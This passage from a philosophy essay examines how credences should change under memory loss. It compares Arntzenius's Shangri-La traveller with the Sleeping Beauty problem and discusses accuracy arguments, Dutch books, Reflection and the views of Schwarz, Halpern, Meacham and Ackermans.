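On the mountain road, the traveller gives heads a probability of 1, so the expected error is

1 × (1 − x)² + 0 × x² = (1 − x)².

This is zero when x is 1 and 1/4 when x is 1/2, so the traveller on the road should want to arrive certain. Anyone who settles on 1/2 before the toss can foresee that they will regret it once they see the road. Schwarz finds nothing wrong with that, since a choice that is sensible on limited information often looks bad to someone who knows more.

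He nevertheless calls the plan to arrive certain irrational. To explain why, he imagines engineers building a robot to make the journey. A coin will decide the robot's road, and the gate will wipe its record of the road. If the coin lands heads, the most accurate robot will arrive certain of the mountains, and if it lands tails, certain of the sea. The engineers don't know which to build, so they do best with a robot that becomes unsure. But if accuracy were all that mattered, the best robot would be built to be certain of every truth, and we wouldn't call such a robot rational, because its beliefs wouldn't be responses to evidence.

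Schwarz therefore proposes to judge a design by its expected accuracy under a rational ur-prior. The ur-prior contains no information about the toss, so the calculation is the same as before the toss, and the answer is 1/2. A traveller who plans on the mountain road to stay certain is using information that the ur-prior lacks. Schwarz compares this to one person controlling another's credences. If you controlled mine and knew something I didn't, you would make me confident of it, and I would be right without having responded rationally to my own evidence. He suggests that an ideal agent would keep its knowledge of the road, while a rational one would lose it.

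We can't work out from the sums alone whose expectations to use. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's accuracy argument for conditionalization, which Schwarz (2025) adopts in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, evaluates a change of belief using the credences the person has just before it. For a traveller at the gate, that favours staying at 1. We need a further reason to use the traveller's expectations from before the toss instead.

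### Norms for agents and norms for building them

Schwarz's discussion of Three Chests distinguishes two ways to read a norm such as "keep what you have learned". It can be a demand on what someone's beliefs actually do, in which case a traveller who came by the mountains complies by arriving certain of that, however the certainty comes about. Or it can be part of a manual for constructing an agent, which has to cover what the agent would do on either road. Schwarz calls norms of the second kind architectural and prefers to read norms about changing beliefs this way. If the gate erases every trace of the road, nobody can build an agent that arrives certain of whichever road it took. In Three Chests, he recommends updating as if you were learning nothing, which leaves a credence of 1/3 in each chest. The same reasoning gives the traveller a credence of 1/2 in each road.

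Under the rules of Three Chests, travellers cannot preserve the information about their route by resolving, while on the road, to arrive certain of it. The experimenter puts you into the state you would have been in had you seen an empty chest, which removes any resolution you formed because you saw the treasure. Only a disposition you would have had anyway can survive. A traveller who was always going to arrive certain of having come by the mountains would be right if the coin landed heads, but only by luck.

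In his paper on non-ideal rationality, Schwarz argues against norms that reward such luck. Suppose you know that a coin toss decided whether someone painted a wall red or used clever lighting to make it look red. You shouldn't be confident that the wall is red, even if it is. For the same reason, he thinks rationality's requirements can't depend on how the coin landed. The mountain traveller must therefore allow for the possibility of a reset, even though it never happens to them.

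### What the guardians replace

In Arntzenius's story, the guardians replace memories, which could mean several things. Schwarz distinguishes three kinds of tampering in Three Chests, and each has a counterpart in the Shangri-La case.

The guardians might plant only memory experiences, giving the sea traveller vivid impressions of mountains without changing the traveller's beliefs. Schwarz says both travellers should then keep the beliefs they had on the road. The sea traveller knew the impressions were coming and can dismiss them, just as someone who chooses to watch a film about the Alps need not conclude that they have been there. Both travellers arrive certain and correct, so their expected error is zero.

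If the guardians instead planted a firm belief in having come by the mountains, a well-prepared traveller might still be able to recover the truth. Suppose the traveller has trained themselves to become undecided at the gate, and the guardians' implant overrides this training if they came by the sea. They can then infer that they came by the mountains if they find themselves undecided, and by the sea if they find themselves certain of the mountains.

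Finally, the guardians might reset the sea traveller's whole state to that of a mountain traveller. No trick can help then, because the traveller's credence once in the city must be the same for both roads, and 1/2 does best as judged before the toss.

The law of Shangri-La requires that travellers no longer know which road they took, which suggests that the guardians do more than plant impressions. If Schwarz is right, a sea traveller who merely had false impressions could still know which road they took, and the plan would break the law. Arntzenius would say that the impressions are enough, because they leave the traveller without evidence. Much of the disagreement about whether to stay certain is therefore about whether a belief can remain rational after the evidence for it is gone. If the guardians reset the traveller's whole state, that question no longer matters, and both sides recommend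 a credence of 1/2.

### Betting against the traveller

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers often take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality, and a bookmaker can easily take money from the mountain traveller. On the road, the bookmaker offers them a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if they came by the mountains. The traveller is certain that it will pay, so they buy it. In the city, their credence is 1/2, so they sell the ticket back for $0.50 and lose $0.40 overall.

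The bookmaker must not reveal which road the traveller took. A traveller who finds a mountain ticket in their pocket, and knows that the bookmaker sells such tickets only on the mountain road, can work out how the coin landed. Suppose, then, that the bookmaker keeps the records and settles all accounts later. In the city, the traveller takes $0.50 in return for promising to pay $1 if they came by the mountains. If the bookmaker makes this offer to everyone who arrives, sea travellers will take the $0.50 and owe nothing.

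No set of bets on the coin can guarantee the traveller a loss if the bets offered in the city are the same for both roads. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, counts a bet as acceptable when its expected payoff is at least zero. Letters stand for the traveller's net payoffs, which are zero where there is no bet.

| Time of bet | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Acceptable if |
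|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | a | b | a + b ≥ 0 |
| On the road | c | d | c ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0 |
| In the city | e | f | e + f ≥ 0 |

The conditions for the first and last rows follow from a credence of 1/2. On the road, the traveller knows how the coin landed, so a mountain traveller needs only c to be at least zero, and a sea traveller needs only d to be. The total payoff is a + c + e if the coin landed heads and b + d + f if it landed tails. Adding the two totals gives

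(a + b) + c + d + (e + f) ≥ 0.

They can't both be negative. In the ticket example, c is 0.10, e is −0.50 and f is 0.50, so the traveller loses $0.40 if the coin landed heads and gains $0.50 if it landed tails.

To guarantee a loss, the bookmaker would have to buy mountain tickets from mountain travellers and sea tickets from sea travellers in the city. That requires knowing which road each traveller took, which the travellers no longer know. Rescorla remarks, about a different kind of case, that losing to a bookmaker who has learned more than you have hardly shows irrationality. His theorems about sure losses do not cover memory loss or the threat of it.

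Briggs also thinks that some Dutch books reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent, and not actual incoherence. Briggs finds nothing wrong with such doubt in someone who faces undetectable memory-wiping in Shangri-La. This defends the traveller's attitude on the road, but not the later drop to 1/2, which still violates conditionalization. Briggs separates the two kinds of Dutch book by asking whether the same bets would also lose in situations where the person's beliefs were different. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), objects that this test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

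The bookmaker's losses on the sea road would not change Schwarz's mind. In his example of the duplicate brain, he says it matters that the builder foresees a loss of their own and could avoid it, not whether the bookmaker can guarantee a profit. The mountain traveller foresees losing $0.40, but whether they can avoid it depends on the tampering. If the guardians plant only impressions, the traveller can keep the belief and refuse to sell. If the gate resets beliefs, the traveller can't make their refusal depend on having seen the mountains. The ticket from the road earns them $0.10, so the loss comes from selling at $0.50 in the city. That price is fair for someone who can no longer tell how a fair coin landed.

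Under a reset, a traveller built to arrive certain that they came by the mountains, whichever road they took, would do worse. Before the toss, they would accept $0.50 for promising to pay $1 if they go by the mountains. In the city, they would pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if they came that way. If the coin lands heads, they lose $0.50 on the promise and gain $0.10 on the ticket. If it lands tails, they gain $0.50 on the promise and lose $0.90 on the ticket. They lose $0.40 in total either way, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know which road they took.

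The betting argument therefore doesn't show that a traveller who faces a reset is irrational to end up with a credence of 1/2. The charge of irrationality is stronger against a traveller who could have kept a true belief but gave it up because of impressions they knew were coming. This traveller also avoids a sure loss if every traveller is offered the same bets, but accepts a squared error of 1/4 when keeping the belief would have meant no error.

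## How the journey compares with Sleeping Beauty

Arntzenius discussed Shangri-La together with Sleeping Beauty, a better-known puzzle about memory and a fair coin. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a version of Sleeping Beauty in 1997, and *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) brought it to the attention of philosophers.

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but she can't tell which day it is when she wakes. What should her credence in heads be at that point?

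David Lewis answered 1/2, because Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she knew that she would wake up whatever happened, so she has learned nothing about the coin. Elga answered 1/3. He thinks that if the researchers told Beauty, once she was awake, that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. Before they told her, "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must therefore have been equally likely too. Given tails, she has no reason to favour either day, so "tails and Tuesday" is as likely as the other two, and each gets 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

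Philosophers call the two camps halfers and thirders, and most published papers on the problem defend 1/3. Halfers disagree about how probable Beauty should consider heads after learning that it is Monday. Lewis gave heads 1/2 and each tails possibility 1/4, so ruling out "tails and Tuesday" raises heads to 2/3. Double halfers say heads should stay at 1/2.

### Arntzenius's dreaming argument

Arntzenius traces Sleeping Beauty to the same source as Shangri-La: the possible duplication of a person's experiences, which makes them spread their credence over more possibilities. Tails would put Beauty in the same state of mind on two days, so when she wakes she cannot rule out that it is Tuesday, even if the coin lands heads and nobody interferes with her memory.

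To argue for 1/3, he changes what happens on the Tuesday after heads, when the researchers let Beauty sleep. Suppose she has a dream that day that feels exactly like waking in the experiment. She will now seem to wake on both days however the coin lands, so there are four possibilities (heads or tails, Monday or Tuesday), and she should give each a credence of 1/4. Then she pinches herself and discovers that she is awake. This rules out "heads and Tuesday" and leaves three equally likely possibilities, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. If, once she knows she is awake, her credence should not depend on whether she would have dreamed on the Tuesday after heads, the answer to the original problem is also 1/3.

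### One arrival or two awakenings

When the traveller reaches the city, they know where they are and what time it is, and they arrive exactly once whichever way the coin lands. Beauty doesn't know what day it is when she wakes, and she wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

The mountain traveller also loses certainty about how the coin landed, while Beauty, who never had that certainty, loses her certainty about what day it is. Schwarz points out that the version of conditionalization he favours for beliefs about the time would let her keep track of the day. She should wake up certain that it is Monday, because on Sunday she was sure that her next waking would be on Monday, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. He calls this position steadfast halfing. If the coin lands heads, she will be right, like a mountain traveller who stays certain of having seen mountains.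 But if it lands tails, she will wake on Tuesday just as certain that it is Monday. Schwarz rejects steadfast halfing because of this risk, as he rejects a traveller's plan to arrive certain of the mountains.

Beauty's loss of certainty that it is Monday therefore corresponds to the traveller's drop in credence from 1 to 1/2. Beauty must then also decide whether the extra awakening after tails should affect her credence in heads, a question the traveller never faces.

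Reflection also fails at different points in the two cases. For the traveller, it holds between the start and the city and fails only on the road. A thirder on Sunday has a credence of 1/2 in heads but is sure that it will be 1/3 on Monday, and so violates Reflection before anyone has tampered with their memory. The thirder can reply, as Schervish and colleagues did about the prisoner with two clocks, that Reflection only covers later times that a person can recognise when they come, and Beauty can't recognise Monday. The traveller on the mountain road can't give this reply, because they will know when they have entered the city.

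### Forgetting and not knowing the time

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, separates these two sources of trouble with a model that represents a story as a set of possible histories, each a sequence of moments. At any moment, there are certain others that a person can't tell apart from it, given their information. If those moments all occur at the same time, the person knows the time. If the person's experiences leading up to each of them are the same, the person has perfect recall.

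In this model, the traveller in the city knows the time but lacks perfect recall. Even a traveller who came through the mountains and whose memories are all accurate lacks perfect recall on Halpern's definition, because their present state doesn't determine which road they took.

Halpern gives the example of someone who sees a coin land heads and later forgets the result, though she always knows the time. Imperfect recall alone is therefore enough to make someone violate both conditionalization and Reflection.

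Halpern attributes Beauty's problem to her not knowing the time. His simplest model of her story leaves out the hours when she is asleep, and in that model she has perfect recall. The same model would also fit someone who never forgets anything but doesn't notice time passing. Its important feature is that she cannot distinguish three moments, one in the heads history and two in the tails history.

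There are then two natural ways to assign credences. The first, which Halpern devised with Mark Tuttle, divides each history's probability among the moments in it. The second, which generalizes Elga's reasoning, gives every moment the full probability of its history and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Moments after heads | Moments after tails | Credence in heads, dividing | Credence in heads, not dividing |
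|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller in the city | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Beauty on waking | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The two methods agree whenever each history contains the same number of indistinguishable moments, as it must if the person knows the time. They can disagree widely when the numbers differ. Halpern imagines a coin with a 0.99 chance of heads, with one awakening after heads and 9,900 after tails. If we don't divide each history's probability among its indistinguishable moments, Beauty should go to sleep 99% confident of heads and wake up about 99% confident of tails. Halpern prefers to divide, partly because he can prove that dividing preserves Reflection for anyone with perfect recall.

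The number of awakenings also affects betting. A bookmaker who offers every arriving traveller the same bets on the coin cannot guarantee a profit, because the traveller bets in the city only once. Christopher Hitchcock showed that Beauty can lose for certain if she is a halfer. On Sunday, she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails, and at each awakening she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it lands heads. She loses $5 either way, because after heads she loses $15 and gains $10, and after tails she gains $15 but loses $10 twice.

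Halpern replies with bets that guarantee a thirder a loss too. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands heads. On waking, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 if it lands tails, but the researchers settle this bet only once, however often she wakes. She again loses $5, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Which answer leads to a sure loss depends on whether we settle bets at each awakening or once per experiment, a choice that makes no difference in Shangri-La.

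### Why agreement about the traveller is not enough

Titelbaum's and Meacham's rules both allow the traveller to return to 1/2, but Titelbaum answers 1/3 for Beauty and Meacham answers 1/2. The difference comes from what each adds to handle self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is.

Titelbaum adds that we may leave such beliefs out if, at each time we are comparing, the person can replace every claim about "today" with a claim about a particular day. We can then apply Generalized Conditionalization to the remaining claims. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty on Monday evening that it is Monday. She knows the day on both Sunday and Monday evening, so we may compare those two times directly. Apart from what day it is, she has neither gained nor lost any certainties, so her credence in heads on Monday evening should still be 1/2.

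Between Monday morning and Monday evening, the only change is that she becomes certain it is Monday, so her morning credence in heads, given that it is Monday, should have matched her evening credence of 1/2. But in the morning she thought it might be Tuesday, in which case the coin certainly landed tails. Her overall credence in heads must therefore have been below 1/2, and it was exactly 1/3 if she considered the two days equally likely given tails.

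Halpern doubts that we can infer how confident Beauty should be in heads, given that it is Monday, from how confident she should be if she learned that it is Monday. He describes a story in which the researchers only sometimes tell her the day. On his method, her credence in heads is 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday, but if she learns nothing, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. Titelbaum's answer may also be unstable. According to *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* (2015), his theory gives 1/3 for Lewis's version but 1/2 after a very slight change to it.

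In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Meacham (2008) proposes a rule he calls compartmentalized conditionalization. Starting from an ur-prior, a person first divides their credence among the possible worlds (complete histories) that their evidence leaves open, then divides each world's share among the times it might be in that world. When Beauty wakes, she can't rule out any world that was open on Sunday, so heads and tails keep 1/2 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out a time in the tails worlds but no world, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. This makes Meacham a double halfer. In an earlier draft, he described his approach as essentially the one Halpern and Tuttle had already proposed.

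Conitzer (2016) argues that one rule of this type, the Halfer Rule, can violate Reflection badly. Under this rule, beliefs about the world respond only to the part of the evidence that concerns the world. In one example, Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, sees a different fair coin each day, and forgets the first waking before the second. On Sunday her credence that the coins match is 1/2. If she wakes and sees heads, she can exclude only the world where both coins landed tails. The coins match in just one of the three equally likely worlds that remain, so her credence that they match falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails, so she can foresee the drop on Sunday.

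A thirder who counts each possible awakening does better in the version with two coins. Beauty sees heads at four possible awakenings, two of which occur if both coins landed heads, so her credence stays at 1/2. The halfer can't rely on Halpern's theorem in this case, because Beauty forgets which coin she saw. Reflection counts against thirders in the original problem and against Meacham's rule in the two-coin version, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

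### Averaging accuracy or adding it up

If the gate resets a traveller's beliefs, the best credence to plan to have, judged before the toss, is the one with the lowest expected squared error. Schwarz applies a similar test to Beauty, but he has to decide how to score a credence that she will have once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

Suppose she plans to wake with credence x in heads. If we average the error over her awakenings, the expected error is

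1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × (x² + x²)/2,

which is smallest when x is 1/2. If we add the errors up instead, it is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × (x² + x²),

which is smallest when x is 1/3. The traveller arrives once on either outcome, so for them averaging and adding give the same total, and both methods recommend 1/2.

Schwarz defends averaging with the case of Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy Fred's body and rebuild it on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a second copy on a moon called Tuesday. If we add up errors instead of averaging them, Fred should go to sleep with a credence of 1/2 in tails and wake with 2/3, though he has learned nothing unexpected. By the same reasoning, someone undecided about an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which people constantly split into copies should grow more and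 more confident of it just by waiting. Schwarz finds this unacceptable and notes that Fred would also violate Reflection.

Because Schwarz uses averaging, he is a halfer of Lewis's kind. On his view, Beauty should give "heads and Monday" a credence of 1/2, and "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" 1/4 each. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. Yet he agrees with thirders that her evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He thinks the two camps are answering different questions. Thirders are asking what her present evidence supports, while halfers are asking how her earlier beliefs should develop when she may lose information. In Shangri-La, both questions have the same answer if the gate resets beliefs.

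This also gives Schwarz a reply to the dreaming argument. He grants that a Beauty who seems to wake on both days whatever happens should end up at 1/3. But in that story her planned credence will occur twice whether the coin lands heads or tails, so averaging starts her at 1/4 in each possibility. In the original story it occurs only once after heads. The two Beauties have the same evidence about the coin, but Schwarz denies that they must have the same credence.

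### Lucid dreams

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, revives the dreaming argument in a form that is harder to dismiss. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream, one in which she knows she is dreaming, early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. Lewis held that being woken is irrelevant to the coin, so he should agree that her credence in heads while dreaming is still 1/2. She doesn't know which day it is, so some of that 1/2 must belong to "heads and Tuesday". Let h be her credence in "heads and Monday", which must then be below 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out "heads and Tuesday", and conditionalization gives

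Cr(heads) = h / (h + 1/2),

which is below 1/2 for any h below 1/2. If she also considers the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, h is 1/4 and the result is 1/3.

Bradley objected to earlier arguments of this sort because their altered stories let Beauty discover that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, which she can never discover in the original. She can't discover this in Ackermans's story either, and her dreams contain no evidence about the coin. A halfer who says that dreaming changes the right answer has to explain why a Beauty who didn't dream shouldn't work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed, and believe that.

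No similar argument counts against the traveller's credence of 1/2. Ackermans's argument works because waking up eliminates a heads possibility, but entering the city eliminates nothing, because the traveller gets there whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Ackermans admits that his argument doesn't apply to Schwarz's version of the story, in which the researchers erase Beauty's memory only after tails. If she were dreaming on the Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday. But Schwarz's method still has a weakness, because it averages over every later occasion on which Beauty first applies the plan she made on Sunday. If the researchers have erased all her memories of the experiment, one of those occasions is Wednesday, when the experiment is over. Including Wednesday gives the other days less weight, even though Beauty knows on Monday that it isn't Wednesday.

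| When the researchers erase her memory | Weight of the heads awakening | Weight of each tails awakening | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night, only after tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Monday night, whatever the coin did (Lewis) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| After every awakening (Elga) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/7 |

Ackermans makes the result look worse by adding awakenings. After tails, the researchers wake Beauty on a million days, erasing her memory each time, but from the third day on they tell her at once what day it is. When she wakes without being told, she is in the same position as before. Yet averaging spreads the half of the weight that belongs to tails over a million days, so her credence in heads should be about 0.999998.

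The obvious repair is to average only over awakenings that Beauty cannot distinguish. Ackermans shows that this restores 1/2 in all three versions, but he doubts that a halfer can stop there, because if accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also care how accurate she will be after the researchers tell her that it is Monday. If she gives that later accuracy equal weight and measures inaccuracy by squared error, her best credence on waking is about 0.42. A halfer could ignore the later accuracy, but would need a reason. The case for averaging is therefore much less secure than the case for the traveller's 1/2, which doesn't depend on how we weigh one awakening against another.

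### Beauty on Wednesday

On Wednesday, when the experiment is over, Beauty's position is much more like the traveller's. She knows what day it is, and there is one Wednesday however the coin landed. In Elga's version she remembers no awakenings on either outcome, and in Schwarz's she remembers one but doesn't know whether it was on Monday or Tuesday. Her memories therefore give her no evidence about how the coin landed, and both of Halpern's methods give 1/2. But in Lewis's version she will remember Tuesday's awakening if the coin landed tails and no awakening if it landed heads, so she can work out the result.

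Kenny Easwaran raised the Wednesday question at a workshop in 2009, and Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, admits that it is surprisingly hard for a halfer. Suppose Beauty goes back to sleep with credence 1/2 in "heads and Monday" and 1/4 in each of "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday". If it is Monday and the coin landed tails, the researchers will erase her current beliefs, and none will carry over to Wednesday. If she therefore rules out "tails and Monday" when she wakes on Wednesday, she is left with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3. A thirder who reasons the same way starts with 1/3 in each possibility, rules out "tails and Monday", and ends up with credence 1/2 in heads.

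Schwarz thinks Beauty should resist this reasoning. She was always going to wake on Wednesday, so she learns nothing from being awake then, whereas a surviving copy of Fred could learn something from being alive if the machine were going to destroy one of the copies. Beauty can instead ask which credence she would like to have on Wednesday, since she will have whichever one she now plans to have. She is 50% confident that the coin landed heads, so she should plan on 1/2. This argument treats her present choice as evidence of what she will choose, or has chosen, at the other awakening after tails. If she considers only what her present choice causes, the answer depends on what she expects to do at that other awakening. Schwarz offers a betting problem as an analogy, in which the only stable price for a $1 bet on heads is $0.50, but he isn't sure how to turn this into a proof about credences.
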